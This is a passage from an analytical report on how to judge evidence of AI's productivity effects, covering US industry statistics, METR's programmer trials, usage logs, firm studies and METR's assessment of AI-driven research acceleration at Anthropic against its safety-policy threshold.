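The averages also hide large differences. Among the 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), software publishers had the largest productivity gain in 2025, at 12.9%, and wired telecommunications carriers had the largest fall, at 10.8%, though both belong to the information sector. Software companies were among the earliest heavy users of AI, so we would expect a capable model to produce a gain like theirs. But they also sell AI, and a company that signs up more subscribers increases its output even if its programmers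 work no faster. The computer industry posed the same problem in the 1990s.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, was more confident. Ma reports that Brown saw output in information and communication technology rising while employment fell, and inferred that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". Brown blamed the earlier job cuts on overhiring during the pandemic, but thought the later ones needed another explanation because business was booming. However, companies can take years to correct overhiring, so it could explain the later cuts too.

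In October 2026, Hatzius of Goldman Sachs reported a link between AI use and slower employment growth outside manufacturing. This conflicts with Luck's results, which show no such relationship in hours. The effect may have appeared since 2024, or it may appear only when manufacturing is left out. Pandemic hiring could also explain the link, since technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and adopted AI early. An analysis that included Luck's measure of hoarding would help decide between these explanations.

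So the later data strengthen the case for an AI effect in software and perhaps in hiring, but not for one across the economy.

### Tests before crediting AI

The simplest check is whether people used AI enough to produce the gain. Workers' reports of time saved imply about half a percentage point of extra productivity a year. Luck's figures show an acceleration of 1.1 points, and Brynjolfsson's show 1.3. Even if every minute saved became output, AI would explain less than half of either acceleration.

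If the spread of AI use caused productivity to take off, productivity growth should at least have risen as use spread. But growth was fastest in 2024 and slower in 2025, although many more people were using generative AI at work by then. This is only slight evidence against AI as the cause, because a fall of 0.8 points is within the usual variation from year to year.

Comparisons between industries or firms should account for earlier productivity growth. If productivity was already growing faster in 2015–19 in the industries that now use the most AI, generative AI can't explain that earlier difference, and today's difference may continue the same trend. The comparison should also match firms with similar hiring during the pandemic and adjust for capital and worker experience. For the growth to point to AI, heavier users should still show larger gains after these adjustments, ideally some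 time after they began using it.

Comparing countries provides a further test, because the same models are sold in most of them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, British and German firms were not far behind American firms in adopting AI. If productivity accelerated only in America, the cause would more likely be American conditions than the models, unless American firms used AI much more intensively.

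A productivity gain also has to last to point to AI. Firms can raise productivity for a while by shedding surplus workers or using their equipment more fully, but both have limits. Growth that continued past those limits, and held up through several rounds of data revisions, would be harder to explain without a change in technology.

### Why a real gain sets only a minimum

Suppose the US acceleration passed all these tests and AI had raised national output per hour by 1.5% over three years. If people used AI in no more than 10% of working hours, they must have produced at least 15% more in those hours than they would have without it:

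minimum uplift = total gain / largest plausible share of hours = 1.5% / 10% = 15%

That would be real evidence that the models were useful, but it sets no upper limit on how useful they were. If the gain came from only 2% of hours, the uplift in those hours was 75%. We also can't tell from either figure what the models could have done in the other hours, or with better tools. The calculation assumes that the gain arose while people were using AI, so an automated system that runs overnight would need a separate estimate.

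The minimum applies to people and models working together. If the insurer's staff correct every letter a model drafts and still finish sooner, the model can write a useful draft but may be unable to write an acceptable letter alone. The gain may also come from easy work. If an insurer saves a tenth of its staff time by having AI sort the post, the saving doesn't show whether the model could assess a disputed injury claim.

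A 15% productivity uplift would add little to what we know about AI capability, because customer-support staff had already gained about that much from an assistant built on GPT-3. Even a national acceleration due entirely to AI might therefore be weaker evidence about current models than an experiment with a much older one.

Brynjolfsson's article contained stronger evidence about capability than its headline figure. He described a small group of "power users" who automate whole sequences of work with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. The group is too small to show up in national statistics. But one well-documented case of an agent doing weeks of skilled work in an afternoon, with the result checked by a person, would establish a much higher minimum for AI capability than 2.7% growth does.

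## Reading evidence from individual workers and tasks

Experiments on individual workers avoid many of the problems with national figures. If researchers randomly assign who may use AI, then labour hoarding, tariffs and interest rates affect both groups alike. Researchers can also see what people used AI for. But the experiments still need willing participants and tasks to give them, and the selection of either can bias the result.

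The customer-support study behind the 14% figure came close to such an experiment. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared staff at one company who got the AI assistant early with colleagues who got it later. Customers decided which problems came in, so staff could not pick tasks that suited the assistant. Problems solved per hour is also a fair measure of their output. But few other jobs are so easy to measure, and the assistant is long out of date.

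### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of AI in programming comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were well known, had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

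The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Listing the tasks in advance was better than counting lines of code or submitted changes, as earlier field studies had done. Those counts can rise without any more work getting done, because AI may write wordier code or programmers may split one change into several.

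Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the programmers' own forecasts. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

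### What the slowdown revealed about the models

Programmers in the trial could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. A programmer who always knew when AI would help could have ignored it the rest of the time and been about as fast as without it, even if the models were useless. The slowdown therefore came partly from programmers using AI when it didn't help. Because the result depended on their judgement as well as the models' abilities, it doesn't set an upper limit on what the models could do.

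The researchers watched screen recordings, interviewed the programmers and considered 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, including overconfidence in AI. The programmers also knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and the projects were large and complicated. The models' work was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Finally, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. This last cause is partly a missing complement, since a model cannot follow a rule nobody has written down. With only 16 programmers, the researchers could not tell how much each cause contributed.

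The result seemed to conflict with METR's own tests, in which models of that period could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average. But METR scored its tests automatically, whereas the people who run a mature project also want documentation, thorough testing and a consistent style. In preliminary work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from these same projects, but did not meet some of these other requirements. Anyone who had inferred from the test scores that models could take over two-hour tasks in such projects should have changed their mind. The trial was much weaker evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, where programmers have less of an advantage over the model.

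In a later article about how it presented the trial, METR called people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a more robust finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but is far from the savings programmers believed they had made. The slowdown was also measured with models that are now well out of date. Because the overestimate concerns how people judge their own speed, it gives a reason to doubt the time savings that workers have reported in surveys since.

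### Tasks that programmers kept out of the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Fifty-seven programmers, ten of them from the first trial, did more than 800 tasks with newer tools, including coding agents.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
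|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect. The evidence that something improved between the two trials is stronger. If the estimates for the first trial and the returning programmers are independent, the difference between them is about 2.3 times its standard error. Better models may not explain the whole difference, because the programmers had also gained experience with AI, and the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

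METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Other programmers refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Some were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

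A better AI tool can look worse when people withhold tasks from a study. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and withholds any task on which AI would save more than five hours.

| | Early tool | Better tool | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 30% on four tasks, 10% on six | 70% on four tasks, 10% on six | 80% on seven tasks, 10% on three |
| True average saving | 18% | 34% | 59% |
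| Tasks the programmer submits | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Saving the researchers measure | 18% | 10% | 10% |

The true saving more than triples while the measured saving falls by almost half. The measurement also becomes less precise, because the confidence interval from three tasks is about 1.8 times as wide as the interval from ten.

How much of the saving METR missed depends on how much work the programmers withheld. The 30% to 50% figure doesn't measure this, because it is a share of programmers rather than of tasks. A blogger called TFD reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%. Suppose 40% of the programmers each withheld a fifth of their work, or 8% of the total, and AI would have saved 80% of the time on it. The true saving would then be 12%. At the same 80% saving, the programmers would have to have withheld about 59% of all their work for AI to have doubled their speed. METR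 thinks the problem affected only a minority of tasks and programmers, so a doubling seems unlikely for those who took part, though it could easily have happened among those who refused.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, also made a rough correction for missing tasks. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The programmer who gained most saved about 25%. Assuming that half of the tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, TFD estimated a saving of 20%. But the missing tasks could have been far more favourable than any in the data. If a task takes two hours instead of 20, the saving is 90%, and if half of all tasks were like that, the average saving would be 48%.

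One solution is to compare two AI models instead of asking some people to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

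Everyone did the same task, so nobody could withhold the work that suited AI best, and the difference between the groups is fairly direct evidence that the newer model is more capable. But it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also covered only one task, whose result is unusually easy to measure, so the speed-up might be quite different in work where quality is a matter of opinion.

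### Why faster work may not be more valuable

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI helps them. It ran the survey between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it phrased the question.

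These answers can both be right, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is only as useful to her project as four hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week has not changed.

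METR (2026) set out the general rule in a note on how people switch between tasks. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time a task takes without and with AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be how many of those tasks a person does before and after AI becomes available. Adding up over all kinds of task,

uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

The first formula measures how much AI speeds up the work people used to do, and the second measures how much it speeds up the work they do now. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in value lies between the two.

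In one of METR's examples, a programmer works eight hours a day. Writing a document always takes one hour, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. The best plan without AI is to complete four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, it is to complete four of each.

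The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.67 times. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI, an uplift of three times. Value rises from √3.2 to √16, an uplift of 2.24 times. The same programmer could give any of these answers in a survey, depending on which question she thought she was answering.

Most of the gap can come from work that nobody would have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps when a Claude model could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would once have taken months, but he had never thought them worth even the smaller effort that earlier AI tools required, so they could not have been worth much to him. Kwa (2026) reports that people at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical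 method for a single check.

Cunningham and Whitfill plausibly suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while national productivity has grown only modestly. A model that helps someone build a website in four hours instead of 120 can do most of the work involved, even if nobody needed the website. The speedup on a particular task, if it is real, is therefore a better guide to what the model can do than the task's value, which is more useful for judging economic effects.

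The METR survey is weak evidence that AI is making people's work more valuable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which is close to the gain that programmers in the first trial believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

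METR's rule also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly. The first trial showed that they may not. Someone who enjoys working with an agent, or overestimates how much time it saves, might spend more time on tasks where it helps little.

Some programmers in the second trial also told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit their agents. If they submitted those tasks, the measured time saving could overstate the gain in value, even though withheld tasks made the saving look too small.

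### What usage logs can show

Usage logs cover far more work than any trial. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from some 235,000 people. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the job tasks they resemble, so comparing its editions can show when people start using the models for new kinds of work.

Logs can also show how closely people supervise AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The models may have been less reliable on those tasks, but scientists might also check harder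 questions more carefully however good the answers are.

The limits of a model's abilities are hard to learn from its logs. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic warned against comparing the two figures directly. METR's estimate uses the time a person would need, not the model's running time, and in real use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

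Estimating time savings from logs is even harder, because the logs don't show anyone doing the same task without AI. Even if Claude correctly guessed how long every task would have taken without it, Anthropic's estimate of an 80% saving would cover only the tasks people chose to bring to Claude, and they are more likely to bring the ones where it helps most. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because programmers kept those tasks out of the data.

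In its note, METR also objects that Anthropic matched each conversation to a broad job task, such as preparing memos and reports, and assumed that the saving applied to the whole task. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on memos, including two hours turning finished notes into prose, and uses Claude only for that part. If Claude cuts those two hours by 80%, she saves 1.6 hours. Applying the 80% to all ten hours would give a saving of eight hours, five times the actual figure. If she also starts asking Claude for memos she would never have bothered to write, each conversation may show a large saving while her output of useful work hardly changes.

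The answer can be very different with a comparison group. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a small trial in which 52 programmers, some with AI and some without, used a code library that was new to them. Those with AI finished only marginally faster, according to PPC Land, and scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67% for the others. A short exercise with an unfamiliar library isn't typical of the work in the logs, so the trial does not refute the 80% figure. But people using an unfamiliar library might well turn to Claude, and their conversations alone could not show how quickly others did the same task without it.

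### Comparison groups in recent studies

Comparing people before and after they adopt AI can also mislead, because other things change in the meantime. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 programmers whose projects had begun using coding agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did those of 228 programmers on projects without agents, so the change is weak evidence that agents make people careless. The clearest change associated with agents was that descriptions of code changes became 77% longer. Agents can write those descriptions, so the programmers may not have put in more effort.

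People who choose to adopt AI may already have been more productive. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) covers both social scientists who adopted coding agents on their own and others who were given access at random. Those who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work higher in quality. Anthropic then recruited researchers who had not adopted agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

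The lack of additional papers is weak evidence about what Claude can do. Six months is a short time to finish a study, and free access increased AI use only modestly. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% in the control group, and the gaps for data cleaning and checking results were 9 and 11 percentage points. If access led an extra 10% of researchers to use AI and doubled their output, the group's average would rise by only 10%.

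A trial of this size would probably miss that. Suppose that the control group also had 400 people and that researchers submit one paper every six months on average, with a standard deviation of one. The trial could then reliably detect only a difference of about 20% or more. Some researchers presumably switched from a chatbot to Claude Code for work they already did with AI, so the number whose work changed may be larger than these gaps suggest.

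Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) had given a much more optimistic estimate a month earlier. It analysed 207,000 research sessions and, according to Radar Digital, put the gain from current technology at about twofold in computational fields. Those fields may suit AI better than social science does. But the twofold figure comes from scientists who were already using Claude, who are more like the volunteers in the later study than the people who got access by chance.

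The best recent evidence on whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted late or not at all. After firms introduced agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes. These increases are far smaller than the eightfold increase in the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm, including people who rarely used the agents.

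The firms did not complete significantly more work. Chen and Stratton rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, and they found no sign that the tasks had become longer. They attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

The increase in the share of changes that reviewers sent back suggests that some of the extra code was worse, which would be a fault in the models or in how people used them. More code of the same quality would have lengthened the review queue, but it would have given reviewers no obvious reason to send back a larger share. The increase could also mean that the changes had become bigger, since reviewers find more to object to in longer changes. A firm could test this by giving its reviewers changes of similar size from agents and from people, without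 telling them which were which.

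## Reading AI use inside the companies that build it

Chen and Stratton studied firms that buy AI tools, but the companies that develop AI models also use them to write code and run experiments. How much this helps them matters for safety as well as economics, because faster AI research could produce models with dangerous abilities before governments or the developers themselves have prepared for them. Developers and outside reviewers have therefore begun to use internal deployment data in safety evaluations.

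### Why AI developers are an informative case

Many of the usual explanations for a weak result hardly apply at an AI developer. Its researchers know how models work, and they can use new ones before the public can, without waiting for a procurement department. A company racing to release the best model also has a strong incentive to change its methods if that speeds up research. If the leading developers had seen no acceleration in their research by late 2026, it would be hard to blame slow adoption, so the result would count against the models' ability to help with research far more than flat GDP does.

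One obstacle remains even here. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster programming may only lengthen the queue for chips.

An acceleration is harder to interpret than a flat result, because AI developers also keep adding staff and chips, and either could speed up progress without help from AI. There is no control group, since every leading developer uses AI. Most of the useful data are trade secrets. The companies also have conflicting interests in the answer, because rapid progress may impress investors but can also trigger a company's own safety commitments and attract regulators. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public.

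### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That invitation led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR took no payment. METR's researchers were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and together they worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

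The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could first use each model. A model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main measure METR could discuss publicly was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed this index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then.

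| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. If we read the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, the pace almost certainly rose, but there is only about a 40% chance that it at least doubled.

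The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of scale matters more. If many of the hard questions in a benchmark are about equally difficult, a model that improves slightly may answer many more of them, and its score will jump. If their difficulty varies widely, the same jump requires a much larger improvement. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty varies, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well.

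METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

Even so, the acceleration was larger than some informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could have interpreted the acceleration as a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that interpretation much less plausible.

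This deployment outcome is a set of benchmark scores, so it isn't independent evidence that benchmark scores reflect real ability. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning models already score so well that further improvement barely raises their scores.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and an analysis of what might slow research down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

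Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It controlled its own conclusions and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anyone without access can test only the public part of the case, which is compatible with any factor from 1.1 to 2.9. These limits don't make the estimate of a doubling wrong.

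### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in pace. The 80% figure is the team's subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before.

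If other factors produced much of the acceleration in late 2025 and the pace has been fairly steady since, this account requires their effect to have faded as AI's grew. METR may have good evidence that this happened, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

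The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, perhaps because that was when Anthropic began to benefit from the same method.

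A new training method should speed up progress once, whereas AI assistance should speed it up repeatedly as the assistants improve. AI assistance should also produce a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers have similar tools. In the public data, nostalgebraist finds only one acceleration at each company. That favours the simpler explanation, a new training method, but the data are sparse and leave out unreleased models.

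Computing power is another possible cause, even though METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. Researchers also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

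speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles experiment compute to match, progress doubles, with labour responsible for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI. But chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them for training and serving customers. It may have added less experiment compute than this calculation assumes, in which case AI's share would be larger.

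Whether to credit AI or compute is partly a matter of definition, since on this account Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. How productive they became matters more for judging capability. Greenblatt's formula implies that, to double software progress, AI must multiply research labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, if experiment compute follows its earlier trend, but only by 2 if compute grows in proportion to labour.

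Cotra infers a much larger speed-up from the same doubling. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, and only software progress sped up. Software progress would therefore have to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, though Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and assumes no extra compute, so she squares that range to get a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

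A single measured acceleration can thus imply that AI made researchers anywhere from two to ten times as productive. It is also weak evidence of what models can do alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What staff surveys add

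Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October 2026. An earlier system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, gave a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times for heavy users of AI. A comment in *wunan's Shortform* had already questioned those figures, citing METR's first trial of programmers.

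Cotra notes that 12 is close to her estimate of 10. But this agreement only weakly supports either figure, because her estimate could easily have come out at 4, and METR's trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed-up. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in labour with unchanged compute makes software progress 3.9 times as fast. Staff may also be counting faster work on tasks that hardly matter to the next model.

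METR had criticised a more formal survey months earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

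METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. Such a report would probably have appeared if the model could do this easily, since thousands of people were using it. The lack of reports would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

Other evidence in the February report was also not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

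### From lines of code to research

Counting code avoids asking people how fast they think they work. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day into its shared projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done.

Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and AI may help much less with those tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is far behind them at judging which goals to pursue. The value of extra code therefore depends on whether it can make up for a shortage of that other work.

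Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily people replace one kind of work with another. If the time it takes to write a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, σ is the percentage by which researchers increase the amount of code relative to other work. If σ is zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is very high, one can almost replace the other. A researcher might run hundreds of quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

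Let s be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, k the factor by which AI speeds up coding, M the increase in code output and U the increase in research output. If AI helps only with coding and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

U = [(1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = k^σ × U^(1−σ)

At σ = 0 the first formula is the bottleneck formula used earlier for the insurer. At σ = 1 it becomes U = k^s, and M equals k. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. An eightfold rise in code then has these implications:

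| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect bottleneck) | Impossible | – | At most 2 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| Very high (easy substitution) | 4 times | Nearly all | Nearly 4 times |

With a perfect bottleneck, even instant coding would only double research output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so at least three quarters of the code they actually wrote would be surplus. With very easy substitution, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and research output could almost quadruple. The same eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with anything from no increase in research output to a nearly fourfold one.

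Kwa rules out very low values of σ because they require implausibly large coding speed-ups. When bottlenecks are tight, researchers move time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could still produce eight times as much code. For σ between 0.5 and 2, the speed-up needed varies almost fivefold, but the research gain barely changes. Code output is therefore a better guide to the research gain than coding speed, provided that researchers choose sensibly what to work on.

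The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. If that share is a quarter rather than a half, the research gain at σ = 1 drops from 2.8 to 1.7 times.

The estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the research gain about 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code is barely useful, the gain falls to 1.5-fold. AI may also speed up routine code more than critical code, in which case the number of lines rises faster than their value.

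Experience outside Anthropic suggests that these problems are serious. In the study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, an eightfold rise in code brought only 30% more releases. If coding takes 26% of developers' time, as assumed earlier, Kwa's formula at σ = 1 predicts a gain of about 70%. Assuming a perfect bottleneck and a lot of surplus code, the predicted gain is at most 35%, much closer to the observed 30%. But the number of releases doesn't measure how much better each one is, and Anthropic's researchers may waste less code than the average developer.

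Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought Kwa had inferred too much from one number. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how its researchers divide their time, because the predicted share of time spent on coding in the table is 17% at one end of Kwa's plausible range and 83% at the other.

Even a correct estimate of research output per person does not measure how fast models improve, because researchers also need chips. Greenblatt's formula converts a 2.8-fold gain in labour into software progress 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's estimate therefore did not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

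Code output also rose gradually, to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Putting these figures through both formulas gives software progress 1.3, 1.6 and then 1.8 times as fast as before. If Anthropic's pace had already nearly doubled in late 2025, as the public scores suggest, coding agents can explain only part of that jump. This agrees with METR's view that other causes mattered more at the start.

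### The August report and the threshold

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company therefore had to rely more on evidence from use. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products.

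The public version of the report put the research speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a more tentative private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

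A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

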